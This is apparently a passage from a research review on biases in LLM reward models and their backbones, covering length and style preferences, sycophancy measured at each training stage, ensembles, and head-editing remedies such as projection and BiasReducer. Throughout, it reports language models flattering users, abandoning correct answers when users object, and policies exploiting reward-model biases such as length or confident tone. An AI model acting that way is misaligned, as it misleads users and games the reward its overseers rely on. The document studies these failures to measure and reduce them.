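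The instructions given to a judge may limit how strongly it passes on its own preferences. Format biases were weaker in UltraFeedback than in the other GPT-4 data, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4 had to rate truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following separately instead of giving one overall preference.

Length preferences also depend on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five LLM judges and found that most, including those from the Gemini and Llama families, favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. When the shorter answer was a truncated version of the longer one, all five correctly preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so their disagreement was about filler. Two developers who label the same answers with different judges could therefore train reward models with opposite preferences about filler,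 even on identical backbones.

To limit the influence of any one judge, Skywork V2 combined verdicts from several LLMs and showed each LLM similar examples that people had already labelled. In an early test, labels from LLMs that weren't shown these examples improved the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while human curation improved it by 2.3.

However, most of the 26 million pairs came from a later stage with no new human labels. One filter in that stage let pairs through without relabelling if the best existing reward model agreed with their original label. That model's preferences could therefore influence the data used to train its successors. All the Skywork V2 models were trained on the same pairs, so any preference that entered this way would appear in both the Llama and Qwen versions and could not be found by comparing their backbones.

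## Sycophancy in backbones and in the reward models built on them

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic reward model gives higher scores to answers that do this. It is fairly easy to show that a reward model favors agreement, but this doesn't establish that the preference came from its backbone, because it could also have come from the preference data. For sycophancy, unlike length, several research teams have compared the same network before and after post-training. But they tested language models that write answers, so their results describe the backbones developers start from, not the reward models built on them.

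### Early disagreement about pretrained models

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) traces the disagreement back to 2022. That year, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with opinions a user had stated, and that RLHF neither added to nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues found the same behaviour in pretrained versions of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters or more, and found that instruction tuning increased it.

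The blog post *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size* (nostalgebraist, 2023) ran one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's pretrained models and got a different result. Davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. A prompt change suggested by a reader raised davinci's figure to 56.7% but lowered the newer davinci-002's from 53.5% to 52.6%. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly sided with the user. Pretrained models from different companies may have differed because the companies trained them on different text.

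*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) then turned to human raters. It described each pair of answers in Anthropic's helpfulness data with 23 features and used them to predict which answer people had preferred. The predictions were right for 71.3% of new pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. All else equal, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs. This finding is about the labels and doesn't rule out that a model was already sycophantic before it was trained on them, though many later papers took preference training to be the cause of sycophancy.

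### Deferring to a claim and giving in to an objection

Yao and colleagues think the early studies disagreed partly because they measured two behaviours. A model can defer to a claim that comes with the question ("I think the answer is B"), or it can give up its answer after the user objects. The team tested both behaviours in 13 checkpoints from five lineages, including pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and the Tülu 3 models trained from it.

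They also separated how far a claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. Let $\hat{a}$ be the model's own answer to a multiple-choice question and $x$ the option the user names. The model's lead before the suggestion $s$, and the part of it that the suggestion removes, are

$$\text{gap}_0 = \log \frac{p(\hat{a})}{p(x)}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \log \frac{p(\hat{a} \mid s)}{p(x \mid s)}$$

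The answer can change to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose a pretrained model gives its answer a probability of 0.60 and the user's option 0.15, a gap of 1.39. A push of 1.5 changes its answer. If the post-trained version gives the same options 0.96 and 0.01, its gap is 4.56, and a push of 3 doesn't change its answer. The suggestion had twice as large an effect on the post-trained model, but counting changed answers would make that model look more resistant.

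Post-training made the leads much larger, by a factor of roughly 2 to 20, but hardly changed which suggestions had the most effect. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons between suggestions, such as whether a professor's statement moves the model more than one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Across all lineages and four datasets, the direction was the same in pretrained and released models in 196 of 200 cases. The tendency to follow a claim in the prompt therefore seems to start in pretraining, though much of it may not be deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" endorses nothing, yet it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement.

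Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects looks more like a product of post-training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models abandoned 20% or fewer of their correct answers at nearly every level of firmness. The released models abandoned more than half of their loosely held answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct abandoned nearly all of them. In the Tülu 3 lineage, the SFT checkpoint abandoned answers most often and DPO reduced the rate, but in OLMo 2 the rate rose at every stage.

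Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, also found a large change at SFT, but in prompts with no second turn. Pretrained OLMo 2 followed a misleading cue on 5.3% of the questions it could otherwise answer, compared with 57.7% after SFT. These rates pool several kinds of cue, most of which are not opinions from the user, such as worked examples with wrong answers and a fake earlier reply by the model. The low pretrained rate therefore may not contradict the claim that deference comes from pretraining. Inside the pretrained networks, only the user's suggested answer left a clear trace, which fits Yao and colleagues' results better than the pooled rate does.

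In that study, the pretrained Qwen2.5 7B followed cues even more often than its Instruct version. Alibaba had used earlier Qwen Instruct models to filter the model's pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues can't test whether this data caused the bias, but if it did, the pretrained model got the bias from other models' post-training.

### Three benchmarks at each stage of training

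Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at every stage with three benchmarks. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct mathematical or medical answer under increasingly forceful rebuttals. The second measures how often it sides with the user's opinion when given two options. The third, ELEPHANT, measures "social" sycophancy in personal advice, such as accepting a questionable premise or avoiding direct guidance. The table gives the scores in percent, where higher means more sycophantic.

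| Benchmark | Model | Pretrained | SFT | Preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttals | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttals | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
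| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that preference tuning is not the main cause. Every model's score after SFT was already at least 92% of its score after preference tuning, which raised the score in only four of the nine cases.

These percentages make the later stages look less important than they are. On the opinion test, a model choosing at random would score about 50%, so only the excess over 50% is evidence of sycophancy. By this measure, OLMo 3 had 68% of its final sycophancy after SFT, not 85%. Most of the rest appeared during the last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. About half of each model's final excess was already present in the pretrained network. On social sycophancy, SFT accounts for almost all of the increase.

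The rebuttal scores are harder to interpret. They are highest in the pretrained models, whereas Yao and colleagues found that pretrained models mostly kept their answers. However, these rebuttals include arguments and citations, and a pretrained model whose answers are unstable may change them for reasons other than sycophancy.

Preference tuning can make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on the training recipe. Both studies found that DPO made Tülu 3 give in less often. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) reported the same result in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, but they also found that DPO raised the rate at which OLMo 3 gave in from 12% to 32%. They used 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study had answered correctly, and 11 objections of varying force. A reward model built on a DPO checkpoint may therefore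 have a more or a less sycophantic backbone than one built on the SFT checkpoint.

### Agreement in the preference data

A reward model also learns from its own preference data, which may favour agreement whether or not its backbone does. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to rate answers in three sets of human comparisons on how far they agreed with the user, and to rate whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The margin in the table is how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected answer did, minus how often it agreed less.

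| Dataset | Margin, all pairs (points) | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is justified. Anthropic's data, which Sharma and colleagues also used, barely favour agreement with invalid moral claims. The preference for agreeing with such claims is strong in Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the chatbot answer they prefer. A reward model could therefore learn to flatter more from Chatbot Arena than from Anthropic's data.

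Rewarding agreement may be a problem even when the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model trained on many valid claims could learn to associate agreement in general with reward. The Bradley-Terry loss does not train a reward model to distinguish "agree when the user is right" from "agree" unless the data include pairs in which the user is wrong and the preferred response disagrees.

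Preference data can also pass on sycophancy without containing any visible examples of it. In about half of OLMo 3's DPO pairs, the chosen answer came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to an objection. Blank and colleagues found almost no difference in agreement between the chosen and rejected answers. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen one just 10.6% of the time. Yet training on these pairs made the policy give in more often, 35% of the time, while training on the same pairs with the labels reversed lowered the rate to 0.6%.

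Blank and colleagues then trained 15 policies on answers from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the policies' rates. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone produced less than half of the increase that DPO did, so most of the increase seems to come from the contrast between the chosen and rejected answers. A reward model's loss uses the same contrast. Blank and colleagues trained no reward models, but their result is a reason to doubt that preference data are harmless just because they contain no flattery.

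When an LLM judge supplies the reward, its instructions can add a preference beyond those it inherited. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B against grading criteria that emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than versions trained with criteria that played down the same values. The team had chosen these values because they were likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

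### Reward models that side with the user's wrong answer

Fein and colleagues tested the five reward models from their length and style experiments for sycophancy. They took questions from four benchmarks, added "I think the answer is" and one of the options to the user's message, and compared the scores of short answers that agreed or disagreed with the user. They counted only questions on which the reward model scored the right answer highest when the user made no suggestion, so a preference for the user's wrong answer can't be explained by a failure to identify the right one.

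The first two columns of numbers below show how often each reward model sided with the user when the suggestion was wrong (ideally never) and when it was right (ideally always).

| Reward model | Sides with wrong suggestion | Sides with right suggestion | Estimated bonus for agreeing | Estimated lead of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 2.16 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 1.47 |
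| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 0.58 | 1.00 | 2.93 | 2.59 |
| DeBERTa | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.48 | −0.07 |

All five reward models preferred the wrong answer at least 24% of the time, so the claim that current reward models reward agreement is well supported. But a reward model can prefer a wrong suggestion either because it rewards agreement or because it only weakly preferred the right answer to begin with.

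The last two columns roughly separate these reasons. They treat each choice as a Bradley-Terry comparison in which the right answer leads by $k$ and agreeing with the user adds $b$. With $\sigma$ again for the function in the Bradley-Terry formula, the two rates are

$$P(\text{sides with wrong suggestion}) = \sigma(b-k), \qquad P(\text{sides with right suggestion}) = \sigma(b+k)$$

The average of the two rates' log-odds is $b$, and half their difference is $k$. The calculation treats all questions as equally hard and ignores the other options, so only large differences mean much.

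DeBERTa and AllenAI-Llama favor users' wrong suggestions at similar rates, but apparently for different reasons. DeBERTa favors the user's answer about as often whether it is right or wrong. Its bonus for agreeing is the smallest of the five, and its rate is high because it has almost no stable preference for the right answer. AllenAI-Llama has a clear preference for the right answer, but its bonus for agreeing is about three times as large as that of any other model. The smaller Skywork-Qwen model favors wrong suggestions more often than the 8B version because its preference for the right answer is weaker, not because its bonus for agreeing is larger.

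### Comparing backbones with training recipes

The rates for wrong suggestions differ by 0.07 between the two 8B Skywork models, which use the same recipe on different backbones. They differ by 0.28 between Skywork-Llama and AllenAI-Llama, which use different recipes on backbones from the same family. On this evidence, the recipe matters about four times as much as the backbone. The estimated bonuses also differ more between the recipes (by 2.3) than between the backbones (by 0.3, with Qwen's the larger).

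Fein and colleagues' results for each benchmark strengthen the case. The table shows the percentage of the time each model sided with a wrong suggestion, and the two gaps in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Skywork-Qwen 8B | Skywork-Llama 8B | AllenAI-Llama 8B | Llama minus Qwen (Skywork) | AllenAI minus Skywork (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 25.2 | 51.0 | 75.6 | +25.8 | +24.6 |
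| MMLU (academic subjects) | 21.9 | 23.9 | 50.0 | +2.0 | +26.1 |
| PlausibleQA (factual questions) | 19.5 | 11.7 | 26.5 | −7.8 | +14.8 |
| BigBench (mixed tasks) | 36.5 | 30.5 | 55.4 | −6.0 | +24.9 |

AllenAI-Llama was more sycophantic than Skywork-Llama on every benchmark. The gap between the backbones changes direction across benchmarks, and the overall difference of 0.07 comes from mathematics, where the gap is as large as the one between recipes. Qwen backbones also made better judges of mathematics in Malik and colleagues' experiments, so Skywork-Qwen may resist wrong suggestions there because it is more confident in the right answer, which would be an inherited ability rather than an inherited preference for agreement.

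As with length and style, comparing single pairs of reward models can't prove that the preference data are responsible, and here the starting checkpoints may differ too. The Allen Institute's reward model starts from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but Fein and colleagues list Skywork-Llama's backbone only as Llama 3.1 8B, which could mean the pretrained or the Instruct version. If it was the pretrained version, Meta's post-training could account for part of the 0.28. Yao and colleagues' results make that somewhat less likely, because post-training left the weight that Llama 3.1 gives to a user's opinion roughly unchanged, though it raised that weight considerably in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

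A more serious problem is that the gap between recipes could itself result from inheritance. Skywork used 26 million preference pairs and the Allen Institute at most about 350,000, and more preference data can weaken a backbone's tendencies, as it did for values in Christian and colleagues' runs. If Llama 3.1 8B Instruct favours agreement and Skywork's much longer training removed most of that tendency, AllenAI-Llama would show more of it even if neither dataset rewarded agreement. The small gap between Skywork's backbones would then show only that 26 million pairs are enough to override the backbones' tendencies. The same test on Malik and colleagues' reward models would help, since they trained Llama and Qwen backbones on the same, much smaller datasets.

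Fein and colleagues' test also covers only one of the two behaviours that Yao and colleagues distinguish. Its prompts put the user's claim next to the question, a setting where pretrained models already respond to suggestions. The other behaviour, giving in to an objection, is more clearly linked to post-training, so it would be better suited to testing what a reward model inherits from its backbone's alignment. Researchers could give a reward model a conversation in which the user disputes a correct answer, then compare its scores for a reply that keeps the answer and one that gives in.

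### A direct test of transfer

To test whether a reward model inherits sycophancy from its backbone's alignment training, researchers would need to post-train two copies of one pretrained network so that only one becomes sycophantic and the copies differ in little else. They would then train a reward model from each copy on the same neutral preference data. If the reward model built on the sycophantic copy scored agreement higher than the other did, the difference would have to come from post-training. If both scored agreement alike, either the preference data would have overridden the backbone's tendency or the scoring head would not have used it.

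In Blank and colleagues' experiment, sycophancy passed through preference pairs from the models that wrote the training answers to a policy, not from a backbone to a reward model. But the experiment produced the two backbones needed to test the second route directly. The policies trained with original and reversed labels share a pretrained network, SFT data, prompts and the text of every answer, yet one gives in to objections 35% of the time and the other 0.6%. The remaining step is to put a scoring head on each policy and train both on the same comparisons.

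The policy trained on reversed labels would be an imperfect control because it learned to prefer the answers of a 0.6-billion-parameter model to those of a much better one. It is probably worse in other ways too, and a reward model built on it might reward agreement simply because it is worse at identifying right answers. To reduce this problem, researchers could build a reward model on each of the 15 policies trained on different pairs of models. They could then check whether a reward model's bonus for agreement rises with its backbone's sycophancy, after accounting for how well the reward model identifies right answers. They should score every reward model on the same questions, because Fein and colleagues' filter selects a different set for each one.

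The neutral data also need care, because pairs that contain no flattery can still carry a preference for it. Taking both answers in each pair from the same language model would remove the contrast between a more and a less sycophantic writer. Any preference left in the data would affect all the reward models, so it couldn't by itself create a difference between them, though a strong one might hide a difference. Repeating the training with 10,000, 100,000 and a million pairs would show how quickly the preference data override the backbone. Training another reward model directly on the pretrained network would show how much agreement existed before any post-training.

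The result would also affect how developers deal with the problem. Starting from an earlier checkpoint might avoid the preference for wrong suggestions if it comes from the backbone's alignment training, but would do little if it comes from the preference data. Fein and colleagues couldn't remove this preference with a simple linear correction without also losing useful agreement, although *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reduced sycophancy in policies by editing the scoring head.

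## Attempts to remove a bias after the backbone is chosen

A developer who finds a bias in a finished reward model may not want to start again from another backbone. Researchers have tried remedies that take less work, such as averaging several reward models or editing a single one. The results also provide evidence about where a bias lies. If averaging reward models built on separately pretrained backbones removes a bias, that bias was specific to one pretrained network. If editing the last layer removes it, the bias affected the score in a simple way, whatever its origin.

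### Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores, so an error that only one of them makes counts for less. In 2022, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving got poor results from ensembles and suspected the cause was that all the members had started from the same pretrained network. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested that idea in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) by pretraining their own backbones.

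Researchers pretrained Google's T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters. The five runs at each size used the same architecture and collection of web text and differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and which part of the text each network was trained on. For each task, the researchers then trained five reward models from each network, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

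None of these backbones had any post-training, so the design isolates the effect of pretraining better than Christian and colleagues' runs, which started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma. But changing the seed varies only the random factors in pretraining, so the experiment can show that a pretrained network affects the scores, but not which kinds of text cause a particular preference.

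The reward models performed almost equally well on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed more when picking the best of many new answers. The table gives results for the largest size. Win rates are how often the chosen answer beat one from the SFT model, according to a bigger T5 reward model.

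| | Summaries, best of 64 (%) | Dialogue, best of 32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice, same pretrained network | 43.3 | 46.6 |
| Same choice, different pretrained networks | 26.2 | 34.5 |
| Win rate, single reward model | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Win rate, ensemble with one pretrained network | 87.3 | 80.5 |
| Win rate, ensemble with five pretrained networks | 90.0 | 81.6 |

We can estimate from the scores how much of the disagreement comes from pretraining. A reward model gave its favourite of 64 summaries an average score of 2.88. Reward models built on the same pretrained network gave that summary 2.63, and those built on other networks gave it 2.35. The gap between the highest and lowest of these scores is 0.53, and models with the same pretrained network shared 0.28 of it, or about half. The share was nearly three quarters in the smallest models and fell with size on both tasks, so chance differences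 in pretraining may matter less in today's larger backbones.

Using five separately pretrained networks added 2.7 points to the win rate on summaries but only 1.1 on dialogue, where most of the benefit came from using an ensemble at all. The larger T5 model that judged the outputs had been trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a Google language model, as the judge. Separate pretraining still helped significantly on summaries. On dialogue, both kinds of ensemble beat a single reward model but did not differ significantly from each other.

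### Errors that the members share

Reinforcement learning exposed errors that averaging could not remove. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained a list. After training against an ensemble of reward models built on five pretrained networks, about half of the policy's answers contained one. Three of the five members produced a similar rise when used alone, so an error shared by a majority was enough to affect the whole ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the original post.

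The backbones had no post-training, so it can't explain these shared errors. The preference data are a likely source of the length bias, since the preferred summaries were slightly longer. The labels did not directly favour lists in this way. The preference for lists may come from the text and architecture that all five networks shared, or from some quality in the preferred answers, such as completeness, that lists appear to have. The policy was an instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2, which probably produced many lists for the reward models to favour.

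The reward models in an ensemble built on Llama, Gemma and Qwen would differ in much more than their random seed. Such an ensemble might average out the difference between "Freedom" and "Love", but it would keep any preference that all three share. For example, all five reward models in Fein and colleagues' style experiment favoured text typical of Qwen2.5 7B.

### Projecting a direction out of the hidden state

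Fein and colleagues tried to remove biases from a single reward model without retraining it. They collect pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature, such as padding, and record the hidden state that the scoring head reads for each answer. They average the states of the padded answers and of the short ones, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$, called a difference-of-means probe. For any new answer, they then subtract the part of its hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ that lies along $\mathbf{p}$:

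$$\mathbf{p} = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{padded}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{short}}}{\lVert \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{padded}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{short}} \rVert}, \qquad \mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, nothing along $\mathbf{p}$ remains.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. Padded answers average (5, 6) and short ones (2, 2), so the difference is (3, 4) and $\mathbf{p}$ is (0.6, 0.8). The head's weights are 1 and 0.5. A short answer at (4, 2) scores 5, and its padded version at (7, 6) scores 10. The projection moves both to (1.6, −1.2), which scores 1, so the padded version no longer scores higher.

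The projection can also remove useful information about quality. A second, better short answer at (5, 2) scores 6, one point more than the first. After the projection it scores 1.4 and its lead shrinks to 0.4, because part of the difference in quality lay along the same direction as padding.

Changing the head's weights from (1, 0.5) to (0.4, −0.3) would give exactly the same scores as the projection, so the method leaves the backbone unchanged. The head may have put weight on padding because the preference data rewarded it or because the backbone already encoded it strongly. The projection could succeed in either case, so its success doesn't show whether the bias was inherited from the backbone or came from the preference data.

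### Biases that the projection reduced

On the mathematics problems described earlier, removing the length direction raised AllenAI-Llama's accuracy on padded correct answers from 56.2% to 75.5% and barely changed its accuracy on short ones. Skywork-Llama improved by only 2 points. DeBERTa's accuracy on padded answers fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, as expected when a reward model that can't judge the problems stops rewarding length.

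The probe was built from mathematics data, but it also worked on the varied answers in RewardBench 2, where DeBERTa's correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. AllenAI-Llama's correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.44 because the edit removed part of the model's penalty on long answers. It is hard to say whether 0.44 is an improvement, since the longer answers may be better.

When the reward models picked the best of 64 mathematics answers, the edit raised their average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa. The four newer models changed by 0.2 points or less, so on this task the edit did little for the kind of reward model that developers now use.

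The method also reduced a bias against answers that express uncertainty. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer, the reward models became 9 to 31 points less likely to prefer it to a wrong one. After the projection, the penalty was below 2 points in every model. The effect on position bias, where a score depends on where the right option appears in a list, varied by model. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the variation across positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points in DeBERTa but did not fall in Skywork-Llama.

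A test of stated confidence suggests a larger role for the backbone than the tests of length, style and sycophancy did. The team added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the right answer and checked whether the label that the reward model scored highest matched its real ability to identify that answer. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama, 0.27 for AllenAI-Llama and 0.18 for the 8B Skywork-Qwen. The gap between backbones was about twice the gap between recipes, although each comparison again involves one pair of models. Removing the confidence directions completely raised Skywork-Qwen's correlation to 0.39 but lowered Skywork-Llama's to 0.13, which suggests that the same edit can remove a bias from one reward model and useful information from another.

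These edits had little effect on accuracy. The average on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length edit and did not change after the uncertainty edit. Fein and colleagues describe the edited models as no worse than the originals within a margin of 5 points. That margin is wide, since 5 points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

### Sycophancy and model style

The same method did not reliably remove sycophancy. Removing the direction for agreement reduced how often Skywork-Qwen 8B agreed with wrong suggestions on BigBench from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also reduced how often a correct suggestion helped on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. With AllenAI-Llama on mathematics, the edit raised agreement with wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7%.

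A second test helps explain the failure. The team trained linear classifiers on the final hidden state to tell whether an answer agreed with a right claim or a wrong one. The classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the hidden state barely separates the two kinds of agreement, no edit along a single direction can remove one and keep the other. A remedy would have to change what the network computes before the last layer, through retraining or a different backbone.

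Fein and colleagues also class model style as resistant, because it is mixed with content and varies with the prompt. The evidence for this is weaker, since removing one direction lowered the scores of classifiers that detect style from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, which is as close to guessing as for some of the biases they consider simple. A linear edit might therefore work better on style than they expect.

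### Editing the scoring head with BiasReducer

BiasReducer, which Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, edits the head's weights directly and chooses the edits separately for each new dataset. It covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy.

The method starts with about 54,000 of Skywork's preference pairs. For each pair, it subtracts the hidden state of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one, then trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference using only a few active numbers. Normally nobody knows in advance what these numbers will represent, so Liu and colleagues reserve one for each attribute. The number for length, for instance, has to follow differences in word count. For most attributes, rewritten answers show which way the number should move. Another number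 captures changes common to all the rewrites.

Next, the method finds the direction $\mathbf{c}_a$ in which hidden states tend to move as attribute $a$ increases, and reduces the head's weight along it:

$$\mathbf{w}_a = \mathbf{w} - \lambda\,\frac{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{c}_a}{\mathbf{c}_a^{\top}\mathbf{c}_a}\,\mathbf{c}_a$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is the same operation as the projection in the two-number example. BiasReducer instead picks the $\lambda$ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than 2 points. For a new dataset, it uses the answers and their scores, but no labels, to rank the attributes by how closely the reward follows them and how much each edit would change the scores. The stronger version combines up to four edits.

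The gains depended heavily on the choice of direction. The directions by which the autoencoder reconstructs each attribute gave Liu and colleagues average gains of about half a point, while the directions $\mathbf{c}_a$ gave gains of 6 to 16 points with a single edit. A direction can therefore describe an attribute well without being the one through which the attribute affects the score.

The table shows average accuracy over five reward models. The retrained versions come from further training on extra preference pairs designed to reduce bias.

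| Benchmark | Original (%) | Retrained (%) | BiasReducer, several edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 52.5 | 56.7 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.9 |

The largest gain, 18 points, was on Arena-StyleConflict, which Liu and colleagues built entirely from pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and the longer one had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%, and the edited models scored 50.8%, about what random choice would give. The edit removed most of a harmful preference for long, formatted answers, but this benchmark can't show that the models became better judges. The limit on lost accuracy gives some assurance that they did not become much worse.

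As a stronger test, the team trained two policies with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. One policy was trained with the original reward model, built on Mistral 7B, and the other with the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged both policies. Lower scores are better for verbosity and sycophancy.

| Policy | Reward used in training | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
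|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | None | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3 4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3 4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Editing the reward prevented most of the extra length and flattery in both policies without lowering quality. This may be a favourable case, because the Mistral model had gained more than any other on all but one of the benchmark averages. The results also cannot be used to identify the source of the biases, because the five reward models differ in both backbone and preference data.

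### When correcting one bias strengthens another

A reward model usually has several biases. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one can therefore lead a policy to exploit another more during training.

Imagine a reward model that adds a bonus for length and another for sounding confident. The policy can write a long, careful answer or a short, overconfident one that is partly wrong:

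| Answer | Quality | Length bonus | Confidence bonus | Score before correction | Score after removing length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and careful | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Short and overconfident | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Training favours the better answer before the correction, partly for a bad reason, and the worse answer after it. The correction would look like a pure improvement on a benchmark where all the answers sound equally confident.

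Lamparth and colleagues produced this effect in real training. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct using GRPO and the Llama-based 8B Skywork V2 reward model. They used no length penalty, a moderate one or a strong one, with four random seeds for each. Going from no penalty to the strong one shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. The policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. Sycophancy and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

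They explain this by noting that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to score answers without hedges higher. Part of the loss of accuracy could simply be because shorter answers leave less room to work out a fact. The penalty was also cruder than the edits above, because it subtracted a fixed amount for each token, whether or not the reward model had overvalued the extra length.

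Lamparth and colleagues also prove that benchmark results cannot, in general, predict how a correction will affect training, because a benchmark scores a fixed set of answers while training depends on the answers that a particular policy can write. They construct four starting policies for the same reward model and the same correction. All benchmark results are identical in the four cases, but the outcomes after training range from a clean success to a fall in true quality. Even knowing the true quality of every benchmark answer would not distinguish the cases. Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment, where a high score on RewardBench 2 did not ensure a good policy, fits this result.

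The remedy is to compare policies trained with and without the correction. Writing $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for these policies, $R$ for true quality and $\phi_j$ for a feature that the correction did not target, the two quantities to measure are

$$\Delta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R], \qquad \Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j]$$

A correction has worked cleanly if quality rises and no other undesirable feature changes. If quality does not rise and another undesirable feature changes, the correction has replaced one bias with another. The team surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias, and none reported enough to tell these outcomes apart.

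The evidence that the projection method meets this standard is incomplete. Lamparth and colleagues retested it by having five reward models choose among many answers, and quality rose for four of them. The exception on AlpacaEval was AllenAI-Llama, whose edited version won 46% of length-adjusted comparisons with the original. These tests did not measure whether the chosen answers had become more confident or more flattering.

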